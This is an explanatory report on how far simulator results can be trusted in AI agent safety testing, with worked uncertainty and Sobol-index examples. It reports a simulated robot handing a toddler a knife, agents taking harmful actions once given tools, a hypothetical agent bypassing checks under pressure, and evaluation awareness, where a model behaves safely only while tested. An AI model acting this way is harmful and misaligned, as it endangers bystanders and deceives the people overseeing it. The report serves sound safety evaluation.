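# How far to trust simulators when testing whether AI agents are safe

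## What a simulator verdict is and how it can be wrong

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions as well as producing text. Usually a language model makes the plans, while other components bring it observations, carry out its commands and keep a memory between steps. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 40 standardised safety tests, uses this definition, with actions that include sending email, running commands on a computer, moving money and controlling physical devices. To find out how often an agent does harm, developers usually test it in a simulator, an artificial setting that responds to the agent's actions roughly as the real one would. A simulator verdict is the pass or fail the tester reaches by comparing a quantity measured in the test with a limit fixed in advance. For safety, that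 quantity is most often the unsafe-action rate, the share of runs in which the agent does something the test forbids.

### Why developers simulate

Asking a model what it would do is even easier, but its answers don't reliably predict what it does. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compared models with and without working tools, under the same prompts and policies. Some models that complied fully in text took high-risk actions when they had working tools. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, found the same discrepancy in five of Anthropic's Claude models across six everyday scenarios. The models were nearly always safe when the scenarios were written hypotheticals. But when one of them, Haiku 5.5, controlled a simulated robot, it brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

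The tester has to decide where the agent will act. Trials in the real setting give the most trustworthy evidence, as *GigaWorld-1* (2026) acknowledges for robots, but they are slow, expensive and hard to repeat exactly. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) lists control over the starting conditions, quicker resets and safety among the advantages of simulating. Safety is often the deciding reason. Nobody can recall an email or a payment once an agent has sent it. Testing whether a robot knows to keep plastic off a stove means setting up a trial in which it can get this wrong, and *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), from a team at Google DeepMind, says that safety evaluation on hardware is often infeasible.

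### Four kinds of simulator

A physics-based simulator calculates each moment from the previous one, using equations for masses, joints and contact forces. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) used one called MuJoCo to put language models in charge of simulated robot bodies, including a four-legged machine and a humanoid. Two of their choices show how much results can depend on details that a reader of the scores might miss. The first was to pause the simulated world while the model worked out its next command, because direct control of the legged robots in real time would take about 83 commands a second and current models manage fewer than one. They disclosed the pause and used it to estimate best-case ability, but a safety test with the same pause would overstate how quickly the agent can react. The second choice was the starting position. When the team let the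 four-legged robot begin on its back in some trials, Claude Opus 4.6 never got it to stand.

In a software sandbox, the programs are real or close to it, and the tester seals them off from anything that matters. The files, accounts and inbox messages are artificial. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which gives agents long tasks on a computer, includes checks for severe side effects, such as leaving the disk full of temporary files or adding users to groups with powerful permissions. Sandboxes are by far the most common kind of simulator. Of the 40 benchmarks that Li and colleagues classify, 34 use sandboxes, another 4 run real tools inside containers (isolated software environments), and one runs on live systems.

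The remaining one relies on the third kind of simulator, a language model that reads what the agent has just done and writes the response. When the model plays a person, it is called a user simulator. τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, uses one as the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 such simulated customers with 451 real people on τ-bench and found that the simulated ones create an "easy mode" that inflates the agents' success.

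A language model can also simulate the tools an agent uses. In ToolEmu (2024), an early example, GPT-4 made up the responses of 311 tools, so a test took about 15 minutes instead of the 8 hours or so needed with a real sandbox. Li and colleagues report that human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu reported to be realistic. That percentage doesn't measure how many real dangers ToolEmu missed, because the reviewers were judging only the failures it had reported. ToolEmu is also dated, since newer models have long surpassed GPT-4.

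The fourth kind of simulator is a learned world model, a neural network trained on recordings to predict what will happen after each action. The Google DeepMind team adapted its video generator Veo 2 for this purpose. The network takes the current camera images and the robot's intended movements and generates the next images. The robot's control program uses these to choose its next movement, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. Testers can create a scene by editing a photograph instead of building it in the simulator. In one test, the edited photograph showed a pair of scissors on an open laptop. When told to close the laptop, the simulated robot shut it on the scissors. The team then set up the scene with real props, and the real robot did the same. This is good evidence that such a simulator can find dangers worth checking, but the published cases are selected examples, so they don't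 show how often it does.

Tests often combine different kinds of simulator. *OSWorld 2.0* puts a user simulator inside a software sandbox for tasks where the agent must ask for information, so it has the weaknesses of both.

### From settings to verdict

Every verdict comes out of the same chain:

settings → runs → measured rate → comparison with the limit → verdict

The settings are everything in the simulator that the tester could reasonably have chosen differently. For example, in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), which tests ability rather than safety, each model gets five practice attempts at a task, then faces ten scored scenes in which the rooms, the lighting and details of the task have changed. In the notation of *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026), a single run takes an agent *A* through a test case *σ* in an environment *E* and produces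 a trajectory *τ* (the record of the agent's steps) and an end state *s_T*. A grader (a program, a language model or a person) examines both and marks the run safe or unsafe. If *k* of *n* runs are unsafe, the measured rate is *k/n*, and the agent passes if this is no higher than the limit.

The knife-carrying robot has a measured failure rate of 30%. That is above any limit a parent would accept, and it would still be too high if the simulator had overstated it by a factor of ten. Bhamidipaty and colleagues warn that they designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the 30% does not estimate how often they would happen in homes. When a measured rate is closer to the limit, a smaller error can change the verdict. Errors can enter at five points.

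Chance is the most familiar reason a verdict can be wrong. Suppose the limit is 5% unsafe runs, and an agent's true rate in the simulator, meaning its rate over an endless series of runs, is 7%. In a test of 100 runs, the agent will still have five or fewer unsafe runs, and so pass, about 29% of the time. Adding runs reduces this chance variation.

Extra runs don't reduce uncertainty about whether the simulator's settings are right. Ten thousand conversations with an unusually patient simulated customer give a very precise unsafe-action rate, but only for unusually patient customers. The choice of simulated user can have a large effect on the results. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), the same assistants appeared to perform substantially worse when Naous and colleagues tested them with user simulators trained on real conversations instead of an assistant model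 told to act like a user.

The discrepancy is the part of the gap between simulator and reality that remains whatever settings the tester picks. In the Veo simulator, for example, an object sometimes appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling a different one, and contact with small objects remains hard to reproduce. *RoboWorld* (2026) points out that errors in a learned world model can compound over a long run and bias the score. Li and colleagues report that more realistic benchmarks find higher rates of unsafe behavior than simpler ones aimed at similar risks. This could be because crude simulators tend to make agents look safer than they are, but the comparison can't settle that, because the benchmarks also differ in the tools they give agents and how they score them.

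The grader can misjudge a run that the simulator got right. Language models that act as judges have known biases, and Li and colleagues report figures for three: about 40% inconsistency when the order of the material changes, scores about 15% too high for wordy answers, and a 5–7% preference for the judge's own output. Of the 40 benchmarks they surveyed, 28 use fixed rules instead. Rules are more consistent, but they miss whatever their writer left out. If a guardrail blocks a forbidden payment, a rule that checks only the account balance will record the run as safe even though the agent tried to pay. For this reason, *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* separately scores what an agent says, what it attempts and what it causes.

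The last source of error is the agent itself. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. Li and colleagues list the risk that an agent may behave safely during evaluation and pursue other aims once in use. A simulator could therefore match reality in every respect the tester thought to measure and still give the wrong verdict, because a single remaining cue can change the agent's behaviour. Repeating the test doesn't help, since the cue is present in every run. The bias can also make an agent look less safe than it is, because a model that thinks it is in a game may do damage it would avoid if it believed the stakes were real.

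### Verification, validation and accreditation

Engineers who simulate aircraft, factories and battles met most of these problems long before language models existed. They distinguish verification, validation and accreditation, any of which "tested" could mean. The US Department of Defense (DoD, 2024) defines the three terms in its instruction on modelling and simulation. Verification determines whether a simulator accurately represents its developer's description and specifications. Validation determines how accurately it represents the real world, "from the perspective of the specific intended use". Accreditation is the official certification that the simulator is acceptable for a specific purpose, so a named person or body takes responsibility for that decision.

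A simulator can pass verification and fail validation. For example, the specification for a sandbox bank might let customers cancel any transfer within an hour. If the code does this, the sandbox passes verification. But if transfers at the real bank are final, the sandbox fails validation. An agent that sends money to the wrong account and then cancels will look harmless in the sandbox, but the same actions at the real bank would lose the customer's money.

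The phrase about intended use matters most. Sargent (2013), in *Verification and validation of simulation models*, holds that a model is valid only with respect to a stated purpose. A model meant to answer several questions must be validated for each one. It may be valid under some conditions and invalid under others, and sufficient accuracy at many points does not guarantee sufficient accuracy everywhere between them. He also says that the required accuracy should be set before development starts or very early in it, and that both verification and validation should be repeated after any change to the model. By that standard, a developer who swaps the language model behind a user simulator must validate the simulator again.

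The Veo simulator shows why a simulator's purpose matters. Compared with more than 1,600 real trials, it ranked eight versions of a robot's control program in nearly the right order of ability, but it predicted lower success rates than the real ones. One of the team's two measures of agreement, the mean maximum rank violation, penalises a simulator only for placing two versions in the wrong order, in proportion to the real difference between them. A simulator that halved every success rate would therefore get a perfect score of zero, and its linear correlation, the other measure, would also be perfect. Such a simulator would be fine for choosing the best of the eight versions, but it would mislead when used for a verdict, which depends on whether one version's success rate is above or below a fixed number.

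In *AI Sandboxes*, Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) write that a claim based on a sandbox result should name the sandbox, the assumptions, the scenarios and the uncertainty. Such a claim supports a conclusion about deployment but does not prove it. They add that "reproducibility is not transfer". Fixed random seeds and saved configurations let a second laboratory obtain the same number, but that number may still be wrong.

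### False clearance and false alarm

A wrong verdict is either a false clearance, where the agent passes in simulation but fails in reality, or a false alarm, where it fails in simulation but would have passed in reality. The over-polite simulated customers make false clearances more likely when the limit concerns success at the task. The Veo simulator's low success rates make false alarms more likely.

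A false clearance harms users and bystanders, often through actions that nobody can reverse, and the harm repeats wherever the agent runs. A false alarm wastes the developer's time and money and keeps a useful agent from people who would have benefited. That loss can be serious, in medicine for example, but the developer can usually test the agent again. People tend to find out about a false clearance from the damage it causes, but they may never discover a false alarm, because the developer holds the agent back and no record of its real behaviour accumulates.

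Sargent describes a similar pair of risks in deciding whether to accept the simulator itself. Rejecting a valid model is the "model builder's risk" and accepting an invalid one is the "model user's risk", which he insists must be kept small. The parallel is useful, but even a valid simulator can clear a dangerous agent by chance.

Lowering the limit makes wrong passes rarer but wrong failures more common. Consider again the agent with a true rate of 7%, and a second agent with a true rate of 3%. Suppose the simulator is accurate and a rate of up to 5% is tolerable in use. With 100 runs and a limit of 5%, the first agent wrongly passes about 29% of the time and the second wrongly fails about 8% of the time. With a limit of 2%, the first wrongly passes less than 3% of the time, but the second wrongly fails about 58% of the time. The right limit depends on how bad each mistake would be, which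 the simulator cannot measure.

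## Theory: how uncertain settings make a verdict uncertain

An agent has a separate true rate for each simulator, though the error rates above were calculated as if it had only one. Changing a setting makes a different simulator, so a tester who doubts the settings needs to know how many other equally reasonable simulators would have led to the same verdict.

### The rate as a function of the settings

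Let *s* be a complete list of settings, such as which model plays the user, how often the tools fail, and how long the tasks are. Let *p(s)* be the agent's true unsafe-action rate in the simulator with those settings. The agent fails in that simulator if *p(s)* is above the limit *c*, and passes otherwise. Structural engineers set up their problem the same way. *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design for structural reliability analysis* (2020) treats a structure's probability of failure as uncertain because it depends on facts nobody yet knows.

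Now give each plausible list of settings a weight *w(s)*, so that the weights add up to 1. The share of plausible simulators that return a fail is

*q* = Σ *w(s)* · 1[*p(s)* > *c*]

The bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 when it doesn't, so the sum is the total weight of the failing simulators. If *q* is 0 or 1, the choice of settings doesn't affect the verdict, though it may still change the rate a lot. If *q* is between 0 and 1, another reasonable choice could have reversed the verdict. *q* is not the probability that the agent is unsafe in reality, because that would require one of the plausible simulators to match reality exactly.

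### Two nested loops

Since nobody knows *p(s)* beforehand, the tester has to estimate it, and that takes one loop inside another:

1. In the outer loop, draw a list of settings *s* according to the weights.
2. In the inner loop, hold *s* fixed, run the agent *n* times and count the unsafe runs, *k*.
3. Compare *k/n* with the limit and record a pass or a fail.
4. Go back to step 1 until there are *M* verdicts. The share of fails among them estimates *q*.

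The inner loop deals with chance variation, which engineers call aleatory uncertainty. The outer loop deals with what the tester doesn't know, or epistemic uncertainty. *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) explains that further study can reduce ignorance, at least in principle, but can only describe chance variation better.

Drawing new settings before every run and pooling the results saves effort, but it gives only the average of *p(s)*. That average can be well below the limit even when *p(s)* is above the limit for many of the simulators. The tester can fix this only by recording each run's settings and sorting the runs by them afterwards.

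Keeping the loops apart takes *M* × *n* runs. *Representation of Analysis Results Involving Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Helton, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) works through the calculation for a coastal dike, with 10,256 lists of settings in the outer loop and 10 million random storms for each list. Those roughly 100 billion evaluations are feasible because each one is a line of arithmetic. Even with a single unknown quantity, *Unified Framework for Hybrid Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty Propagation via Decoupled Multi-Probability* (2025) needed 201 outer points with 10,000 inner samples each, about 2 million evaluations in all, to check a faster method that used 2,000. An agent's run can take minutes and cost money, so testers of agents will have to use far smaller loops.

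### An example with eight simulators

Consider an invented customer-service agent and a simulator with three doubtful settings. Setting A is 1 if the simulated user is pushy and 0 if not. Setting B is 1 if the tools sometimes return faults, and setting C is 1 if the tasks are long. The tester thinks each value equally likely, and the three settings independent, so all eight combinations have the same weight. The agent's true rate, in per cent, is

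*p* = 1 + 3C + 5AB

The limit is 5%. Long tasks always add three percentage points. A pushy user adds nothing alone, and neither do faulty tools, but together they add five points. Perhaps the agent retries a failed refund request later and explains the rules to a pushy user, but starts bypassing checks when the user is pushy and the refund tool is broken.

| A: pushy user | B: tool faults | C: long tasks | True rate | Verdict on the true rate | Chance of a fail in a 200-run test |
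|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1% | pass | under 0.001% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 4% | pass | 18% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1% | pass | under 0.001% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4% | pass | 18% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1% | pass | under 0.001% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4% | pass | 18% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 6% | fail | 66% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 9% | fail | 97% |

Six simulators pass the agent and two fail it, so *q* is 25%. The average rate is 3.75%, well under the limit.

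Suppose the tester starts from the default in the top row and changes one setting at a time. The rate stays at 1% with a pushy user or faulty tools and rises to 4% with long tasks, and every verdict is a pass. The tester would wrongly conclude that the verdict is robust and that only task length matters. Venton and Wright (2024), in *Good practice in sensitivity analysis for metrology*, warn that this method neglects interactions between inputs and samples very little of the input space. The method is still popular, and they cite a review in which 34% of the papers surveyed used it.

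The result also depends on the starting point. If the default had been pushy users, working tools and short tasks, switching on the faults would have immediately exposed a 6% rate. A tester who knew the harsher value of each setting could have gone straight to the bottom row, but people often don't know which value is harsher. Long tasks, for example, might give an agent more chances to do harm, or more time to notice its mistakes.

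Trying every combination avoids the problem, but each two-valued setting doubles the number of simulators. Three settings give eight simulators, and twenty give more than a million. The usual solution is to draw combinations at random. Ten random draws from the eight simulators would miss both failing ones only about 6% of the time, whereas changing one setting at a time from the top row always misses them. Estimating *q* takes more draws than finding a single fail. With 100 draws and a true share of 25%, the estimate has a standard error of about four percentage points, even if the inner loop introduces no errors.

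### Adding chance variation

The inner loop makes mistakes because it has a finite number of runs. The last column of the table gives exact binomial probabilities for 200 runs in each simulator, where an agent fails if more than 10 runs are unsafe. An agent with a true unsafe rate of 4% fails 18.0% of the time, and one with a true rate of 6% passes 34.1% of the time.

If the tester picks one of the eight simulators at random and does 200 runs, the probability of a fail is 27%. This is close to the 25% that perfect measurement would give, but only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. About a quarter of the fails come from simulators whose true rate is 4%, and about 6% of the passes come from simulators whose true rate is above the limit.

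The variance of the measured rate shows how much each source contributes:

Var(*k/n*) = Var[*p(s)*] + E[*p(s)*(1 − *p(s)*)] / *n*

Here E means the average over the plausible simulators. In the example, the first term is 6.94 squared percentage points and the second, with 200 runs, is 1.77. Settings therefore account for about 80% of the variance and chance for the rest. With 2,000 runs and a fail above 100, the chance term drops to 0.18, and the two error rates fall from 18% and 34% to about 1% and 3%. The 6.94 doesn't change, and neither does the disagreement between the six simulators and the two. (Sobol indices, which the next section explains, divide the 6.94 among the settings.)

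So the tester has to decide how to divide the runs among the simulators. Running all eight 200 times each takes 1,600 runs. Using all 1,600 on the default simulator would measure its 1% rate to within about half a percentage point, but would reveal nothing about the other seven.

### Unknown settings and varying ones

Some customers are pushy and others are polite, but the example so far has assumed that one of the eight combinations is right and the tester doesn't know which. Whether an uncertainty counts as randomness or as ignorance depends on the question. Roy and Oberkampf (2011) illustrate this with a factory part in *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing*. The part's length is random if the question is about any part from the production line, but it is a fixed number that someone could measure if the question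 is about one particular part.

The verdict depends on this choice. If the agent will meet all eight situations equally often, its overall rate in use is the average, 3.75%, and it passes. If it will be used in only one of them, and we don't know which, it has a one in four chance of failing. Some factors can also vary during use while others stay fixed. Suppose half the customers are pushy, but the state of the tools and the length of the tasks are fixed and unknown. Pushiness then belongs in the inner loop, where it averages out, and four simulators remain, with rates of 1%, 3.5%, 4% and 6.5%. One in four still fails, but the failing one combines faulty tools with long tasks, so a tester could not identify it by looking for pushy users.

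An average can also hide a higher rate in one group. The overall rate is 3.75%, but customers whose conversations fall in the 9% row face a rate of 9%. A tester who wants the limit to protect each group therefore has to compare each group's rate with the limit separately.

Roy and Balch (2012), in *A Holistic Approach to Uncertainty Quantification with Application to Supersonic Nozzle Thrust*, add a condition on the order of the loops. Putting the unknown quantities in the outer loop gives correct results if they are constants or are independent of the random ones. A tool's fault rate might meet that condition, but it would not if faults became more common when users were most demanding. When the dependence is unknown, Roy and Balch recommend reversing the loops by drawing the random quantities first and then finding the range of results that the unknown ones allow. The two orders can give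 noticeably different answers.

### When no distribution is defensible

The 25% figure depends on the equal weights. In the example, the agent fails exactly when A and B are both 1. If *a* is the probability of a pushy user, *b* is the probability of faulty tools, and the two are independent, then *q* = *ab*. Setting both to 50% gives 25%, setting both to 90% gives 81%, and setting both to 10% gives 1%. A tester with no evidence about *a* and *b* can get almost any value of *q* by choosing them.

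One response is to drop the weights and keep only the range. Roy and Oberkampf represent ignorance as an interval in which no value is treated as more likely than another. For the eight simulators, this gives a rate somewhere between 1% and 9%. If the whole interval were on one side of the limit, we could reach a verdict without having to defend a distribution, but here the limit falls inside the interval, so the range alone doesn't settle the verdict.

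Often the tester knows more than an interval but less than a full distribution. A probability box, or p-box, represents this partial knowledge. Ferson and colleagues define it as a pair of curves that enclose an imprecisely known distribution. For every value *x*, the lower curve gives the smallest probability that the quantity is at most *x*, and the upper curve gives the largest. A single known distribution is the special case where the curves coincide, and a plain interval is another.

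Suppose that service records support only the statement that *a* and *b* each lie between 30% and 70%. The settings are independent, and long tasks are still as likely as short ones. The product *ab* then lies between 9% and 49%, which fixes the box:

| Rate of at most | Smallest share of simulators | Largest share of simulators |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25.5% | 45.5% |
| 4% | 51% | 91% |
| 6% | 75.5% | 95.5% |
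| 9% | 100% | 100% |

No simulator has a rate between 4% and 6%, so the 4% row also gives the share that passes at the 5% limit, which is between 51% and 91%. This range depends partly on the assumption that pushy users and tool faults occur independently. If they might tend to occur together, or to occur separately, *q* could be anything from 0% to 70%.

*Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) disputes that ignorance needs special treatment. It argues that there is no reason ordinary probability can't represent ignorance, either as a degree of belief or as a pragmatic choice, and says that most of the literature agrees. The dike calculation shows how much the choice can matter. Helton and colleagues had ranges for eight poorly known quantities, such as the thickness of the blocks that face the dike. When they treated the ranges as intervals, the yearly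 probability of failure could be anywhere from 0 to about 4.3%. When they assumed that every value in each range was equally likely, the highest probability of failure in 10,000 random draws was about 1.8%. The 4.3% figure appeared only when they added the 256 combinations of the ranges' endpoints.

If the limit were 2% a year, an engineer using the uniform distributions would be more than 99.9% sure that the dike meets it. Using the intervals, the same engineer couldn't say whether it does. The engineer knows no more about the dike in the first case than in the second, so the confidence comes entirely from assuming that the values are equally likely and independent. That is a good reason to distrust uniform weights chosen out of ignorance. The intervals have a drawback too. They count fully the possibility that all eight quantities are at their worst together, and a tester who applied that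 standard to agents with twenty uncertain settings might never pass one.

A little evidence can narrow the interval. Helton and colleagues repeated the exercise as if five equally credible experts had each given a range for three of the eight quantities. They assumed no distribution within those ranges, and the highest probability anyone could assign to a failure rate above 2% fell from 100% to 2.4%. For an agent test, records of how often the real tools fail could narrow the interval in the same way. If no such evidence exists and the interval still extends to both sides of the limit, the tester needs a third result besides pass and fail, which a later section discusses.

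### The part that no setting removes

All of this concerns disagreement among simulators. They can also agree and be wrong together. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, gave the standard treatment of that problem. Calibration means adjusting a model's settings until its output fits observations. Their method allows for whatever uncertainty about the settings is left after fitting, and it also tries to correct for the mismatch that remains at even the best-fitting values. In the notation of O’Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, the relation is

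*z* = *η(x, θ)* + *δ(x)* + *ε*

Here *z* is an observation of the real system under conditions *x*, *η* is the simulator's output with settings *θ*, and *ε* is random error in the observation. The remaining term, *δ(x)*, is the discrepancy, which can vary with the conditions.

O'Hagan shows what happens without it, using a machine that turns effort into work. The simulator assumes that work is proportional to effort, *y* = *βx*. The true value of *β*, the machine's efficiency at very low effort, is 0.65. The machine loses some work to friction, and the loss grows with effort. Fitting the simulator to 11 observations at efforts between 0.1 and 4 gives an estimate of 0.562 with a standard deviation of 0.029. With 91 observations, the estimate is 0.571 with a standard deviation of 0.012. The estimate barely moves, but the standard deviation shrinks so much that the true value is now more than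 six standard deviations away instead of three. The best-fitting value also depends on the range of efforts observed, and it settles at 0.529 for efforts between 2 and 6.

Adding the discrepancy term stops the false confidence from growing, but it doesn't recover the right value of *β*. For any *θ*, some function *δ* makes the sum match reality perfectly, so we can't tell from observations alone how much of a mismatch is due to bad settings and how much to a bad simulator. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O’Hagan calibration model* (2017) accepts this criticism of the method for finding settings, but argues that the method is more robust for predicting the real system. O'Hagan agrees for conditions within the range of the data. Far outside that range, there is no information about the discrepancy, and the prediction falls back on the uncorrected simulator.

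For an agent test, the corresponding statement is

real unsafe-action rate = *p(s\**) + *d*

where *s\** is the best available list of settings and *d* is the discrepancy. Varying the settings reveals nothing about *d* if every version of the simulator shares the same defect. Imagine twelve user simulators, each with a different language model behind it, that all give rates between 1.8% and 2.2%. The spread is tiny and *q* is zero. But if all twelve models learned to be patient and polite, and real customers are neither, the real rate could be 7%. A cue that tells the agent it is in a test would have the same effect.

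A smaller discrepancy can also matter. Adding two points to every rate in the eight-simulator table would move the three simulators at 4% to 6%, and the agent would fail on five of the eight instead of two. Any increase of more than one point would be enough to make those three fail.

Only observations of the real system can measure *d*. Roy and Balch propose treating the remaining uncertainty about the model as a further interval and widening the p-box by that amount on both sides. Measuring a real rate near 4% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,500 real runs, during which the agent would do something forbidden about 60 times. And because the discrepancy varies with conditions, 1,500 supervised conversations about refunds would be weak evidence of how the same agent behaves when a customer attempts fraud.

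## Theory: using Sobol indices to find the settings that decide the verdict

When plausible simulators disagree about an agent, the tester can use real observations to find out which ones to believe. These observations are hard to collect, so it helps to know which settings cause the disagreement. Sobol indices, named after Ilya Sobol, who published the method in 1990, measure how much of the disagreement each setting causes. To calculate them, the tester varies all the settings together over their whole plausible ranges, instead of changing one at a time from a default.

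### Dividing the variance

Let *Y* be the output that the tester wants to explain. It could be the unsafe-action rate, or the verdict written as 1 for a fail and 0 for a pass. If the *d* settings are independent, the variance of *Y* splits exactly into parts:

Var(*Y*) = Σ *V_i* + Σ *V_ij* + … + *V_12…d*

*V_i* is the part due to setting *i* on its own. *V_ij* is the extra part that appears only when settings *i* and *j* change together, and the later terms do the same for larger groups. The first-order Sobol index of setting *i* is *V_i* as a share of the whole:

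*S_i* = Var(E[*Y* | *X_i*]) / Var(*Y*)

To compute it, fix setting *i* at one value and average *Y* over all the other settings. Repeat this for each value that setting *i* can take, then measure how much the averages vary.

The total Sobol index adds every interaction in which the setting takes part:

*T_i* = E[Var(*Y* | *X_~i*)] / Var(*Y*)

Here *X_~i* means all the settings except *i*. For the total index, we fix those other settings, measure how much *Y* still varies when only setting *i* changes, and average that variation over the other settings' values. First-order indices add up to at most 1, and any shortfall from 1 is due to interactions. Total indices add up to at least 1, because an interaction between two settings counts towards both.

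Papaioannou and Straub (2024), in *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes*, explain that the first-order index helps to decide which settings to investigate and the total index helps to decide which to leave at their defaults. Learning the true value of the setting with the highest first-order index removes the most variance on average. A setting can stay at its default if its total index is close to zero, but a low first-order index does not guarantee this.

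### The eight simulators by hand

In the previous section's example, the unsafe-action rate was 1 + 3C + 5AB per cent, where A stands for a pushy user, B for tool faults and C for long tasks. The variance of two equally likely values is the square of half the gap between them, so we can do the decomposition by hand.

The average rate is 2.25% with short tasks and 5.25% with long ones. Half the gap is 1.5, and squaring it gives C's contribution of 2.25 to the total variance of 6.94, which is a first-order index of 0.32. The average rate is 2.5% with polite users and 5% with pushy ones. Half that gap is 1.25, so A contributes 1.56, an index of 0.23. B contributes the same amount. The remaining 1.56 comes from the interaction between A and B.

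The ranking is completely different for the verdict at the 5% limit. A quarter of the simulators fail whether the tasks are short or long, so C has an index of zero. None fail with polite users and half fail with pushy ones, so the variance due to A alone is the square of half that gap, 0.25² = 0.0625. The total variance of the verdict is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, which gives A a first-order index of 1/3. B has the same index, and the interaction between A and B accounts for the remaining third.

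| Output | C: first-order | C: total | A or B: first-order | A or B: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Verdict, limit 3% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Verdict, limit 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Verdict, limit 8% | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.57 |

A tester who looked only at the first-order indices of the rate would investigate how long real tasks are, but the answer couldn't change the verdict at 5%. Finding out whether real users are polite or pushy is far more useful, because all four remaining simulators pass if users are polite, while two of the four fail if they are pushy.

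The other rows show that the limit matters as much as the simulator. At 3%, long tasks are enough to make the agent fail, so C dominates. At 8%, the agent fails only in the worst of the eight simulators, and all three settings matter equally. A developer who changes the limit therefore has to recompute the verdict indices, but can reuse the same runs.

A setting's total verdict index is the probability that redrawing only that setting changes the verdict, divided by the probability that two independently drawn simulators give different verdicts. The second probability is 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of simulators that fail, and it equals 37.5% in the example. Redrawing only setting A changes the verdict 25% of the time, so A's total index is 25% / 37.5% = 2/3.

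### The two-matrix method

With more settings, or settings that can take any value in a range, the tester has to estimate the indices by sampling. A standard method reuses each list of settings several times, which avoids the nested loops the formulas seem to require. The description below follows Hefele (2023), *A Framework for Variance Based Sensitivity Analysis Applied to Stochastic Modelling*, with the matrices renamed G and H to avoid confusion with settings A and B.

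1. Draw *N* random lists of settings and write them as the rows of a matrix G. Draw *N* more for a second matrix H.
2. For each setting *i*, make a hybrid matrix G*_i* by copying G and replacing only its column *i* with the one from H.
3. Measure the output *y* for every row of every matrix.
4. Estimate the first-order part as *V_i* ≈ (1/*N*) Σ *y*(H) · [*y*(G*_i*) − *y*(G)].
5. Estimate the numerator of the total index as (1/2*N*) Σ [*y*(G) − *y*(G*_i*)]².
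6. Divide both by the variance of the output.

Corresponding rows of H and G*_i* share only setting *i*, so their outputs rise and fall together only to the extent that *i* matters on its own. Between G and G*_i*, only setting *i* changes in each row, so any difference in their outputs involves that setting.

Suppose a row of G has a pushy user, working tools and long tasks, which together give a rate of 4%. The matching row of H has a polite user, faulty tools and short tasks. Swapping H's polite user into the G row leaves the rate at 4%. Swapping in only the faulty tools raises it to 9%, a squared difference of 25. Swapping in only the short tasks lowers it to 1%, a squared difference of 9. Over many rows, the squared differences for task length average 4.5, and half of that is 2.25, which matches the calculation by hand.

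The method uses *d* + 2 matrices of *N* rows each, so it needs *N*(*d* + 2) lists of settings. With 10 settings and *N* = 1,000, that is 12,000 lists. If each list needs 200 runs to measure a rate, the total is 2.4 million agent runs. At five minutes a run, that is nearly 23 years of agent time, although many of the runs can be done in parallel.

### Choosing the output

In the example, running the agent once for each list and analysing whether that run was unsafe would save runs but be nearly useless. The average unsafe-action rate is 3.75%, so the variance of a single outcome is 0.0375 × 0.9625, or about 0.036. The settings account for only 0.0007 of that, about 2%, and chance accounts for the rest. A tester might wrongly conclude that the settings barely matter, even though they decide whether the agent passes.

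Rates measured from 200 runs are much better, but chance still distorts the indices. It adds 1.77 to the variance, raising it from 6.94 to 8.71, so the first-order index of C falls from 0.32 to 0.26. The total indices are distorted more, because step 5 squares a difference between two noisy measurements. A setting with no effect would seem to have a total index of about 20% (1.77/8.71), or 98% with single runs.

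For the rate, if *k* of the *n* runs in a row were unsafe, the tester can estimate that row's chance variance as (*k*/*n*)(1 − *k*/*n*)/(*n* − 1), then subtract the average of these estimates from both the numerator and the total variance. *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (2026) is about correcting the bias from an inner loop and dividing a budget between the loops.

That subtraction doesn't work for the verdict, because chance changes the verdict only in simulators near the limit. With 200 runs per simulator, chance explains about 44% of the variance of the measured verdict. The first-order indices of A and B fall from 33% to about 17%, and C seems to have an index of about 6%, although its true index is zero. With 2,000 runs per simulator, C's measured index drops below 0.1%. A tester with a fixed number of runs could stop early on simulators clearly far from the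 limit and use the saved runs on the others.

### When failures are rare

Engineers developed verdict indices to study floods and collapsing structures. Raguet and Marrel (2018), in *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures*, trace the general idea to environmental scientists who, in 1980, compared the inputs that led to a critical outcome with those that did not. Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021), in *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, credit the first Sobol version to a 2012 paper by Li (not the Li who wrote the benchmark survey). They give the example of a river, where ordinary indices show which inputs influence the water level and verdict indices show which ones influence whether there is a flood.

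Raguet and Marrel separate this from conditional analysis, which looks only at cases where the critical outcome has already happened. The two analyses can give opposite results. In both of the example's failing simulators, the user is pushy and the tools have faults, so task length (C) explains the whole difference between their rates of 6% and 9%. C therefore matters to a developer who wants to know what makes a bad situation worse, even though it has no influence on the verdict.

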